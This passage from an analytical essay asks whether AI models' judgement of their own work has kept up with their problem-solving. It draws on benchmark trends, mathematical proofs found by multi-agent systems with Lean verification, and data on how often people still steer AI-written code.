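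The estimate is based mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is uncertain how the index relates to broader abilities. If problem-solving and judgement are one ability, judgement should have improved faster too. The gap between them may have widened quickly if they are separate. An index built from well-specified tasks would rise in both cases, so the acceleration alone doesn't show whether they are the same ability.

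Two weeks later, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, including some with no clear answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

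This favours the feedback explanation over the idea of one general ability, because the weakness appears where reinforcement learning provides the least feedback. It also fits the idea of separate abilities, if judging arguments and judging one's own thinking are part of the same ability. They plausibly are, because a model that misjudges other people's philosophical arguments will probably misjudge its own, and then it has little basis for deciding whether to keep working on them. But designing an evaluation also takes knowledge and taste, and a model could design a weak one while knowing it was weak.

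OpenAI's internal figures do not clearly match any of these accounts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. The agents were better at monitoring work than doing it, while one might expect the opposite from a system with strong skills and weak metacognition. However, a training run gives an agent graphs and error messages to read, which its own reasoning does not. The coding result also shows that feedback alone does not guarantee success, since code is among the easiest kinds of work to test.

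### Who made the decisions in the mathematical results

The proofs of late 2026 are the best evidence of how well AI can now solve problems. They don't settle whether models judge their own thinking well, because the models did not work alone. Finding a long proof requires dropping many bad ideas, but people could have chosen the problem, and software could have divided the work among many copies of a model and decided when to end it.

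Google DeepMind's work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture shows how much this matters. The conjecture concerns class groups, which measure how far a number system departs from unique factorisation into primes. In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted the average size of certain parts of these groups. One part, the 5-torsion subgroup, contains the elements that give the identity element when raised to the fifth power. The new proof shows that the average size of this subgroup is exactly 2 for one family of number systems, the imaginary quadratic fields, as predicted.

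*DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the papers credit the arguments to Cogentic, DeepMind's multi-agent system. *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), adds that a second system, Aletheia2, took part, that both ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and that the mathematician Carlo Pagano was the only human collaborator. Cogentic also wrote the Lean proofs of the main theorems in full.

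Mathematicians had stated the target, including the exact value of 2, four decades earlier, so the agents did not have to work out what to prove. Pagano guided the work and may have made some of the decisions about direction. A system of several agents also needs a way to assign work and end failed attempts. A model may make those decisions by judging how each line of argument is going, or the software may follow fixed rules. The finished proof would look the same in either case.

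With a reliable checker, a system can even manage without much judgement. Suppose each attempt at a lemma has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. If the software runs 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-0.98^{200}\approx 98\%$$

The software only has to run every attempt through Lean and keep one that passes, so no model has to judge which attempts are promising. Without Lean, someone would have to pick out the four or so good proofs from about 196 bad ones, and the model's ability to judge its own work would matter a great deal. A proof as long as the Cohen–Lenstra one surely took more than repeated independent attempts, since attempts must build on each other. But the example shows why a proof is poor evidence of how the model that wrote it decides when to stop.

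Other results from the same months raise the same problem. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, describes how OpenAI's agents reached a proposed solution to a major, long-studied problem in 88 hours. The agents may have kept finding good reasons to continue, or nobody may have told the software to stop. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the November results, which include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It also mentions a 16-year-old who solved combinatorial problems with an AI pipeline she ran from her laptop, in which a person had built the control around the model.

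We would expect these successes if problem-solving and judgement are one ability, or if models have learned good judgement in mathematics from checked answers. They could also occur if models still judge poorly but people and software make up for it. Data on failures would better distinguish these explanations, especially how long the same systems persisted with problems they never solved, and whether a model, a rule or a person ended each attempt.

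### How much people still steer

Ordinary programming gives a better idea of how often people step in. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Programming has many checkable outcomes, so based on the feedback explanation, we might have expected less supervision.

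The 88% covers very different kinds of help, though. A person may have stopped an agent that was pursuing a bad idea, which would mean the agent had judged badly. Or the person may have supplied a fact the agent couldn't have known, or chosen between two designs that both worked. If an agent recognised that it was stuck and asked for help, the change would presumably count towards the 88%, even though asking was the right decision.

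*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from Google and OpenAI with the length of task that benchmark scores imply models can handle, measured by how long the task would take a person. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier than tests and have less clear goals, so judgement learned from tidy, checkable tasks should fail there. But missing background knowledge and stricter standards would also shorten the tasks models can complete, and the ratio combines all these effects.

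People also make the largest decisions about effort themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or pause. A model faces the same choices within a single reasoning trace, but people make them over months and with far more money at stake. OpenAI says that how it proceeds must depend on its ability to preserve human control, so it would have reason to leave these decisions to people even if its models made them well.
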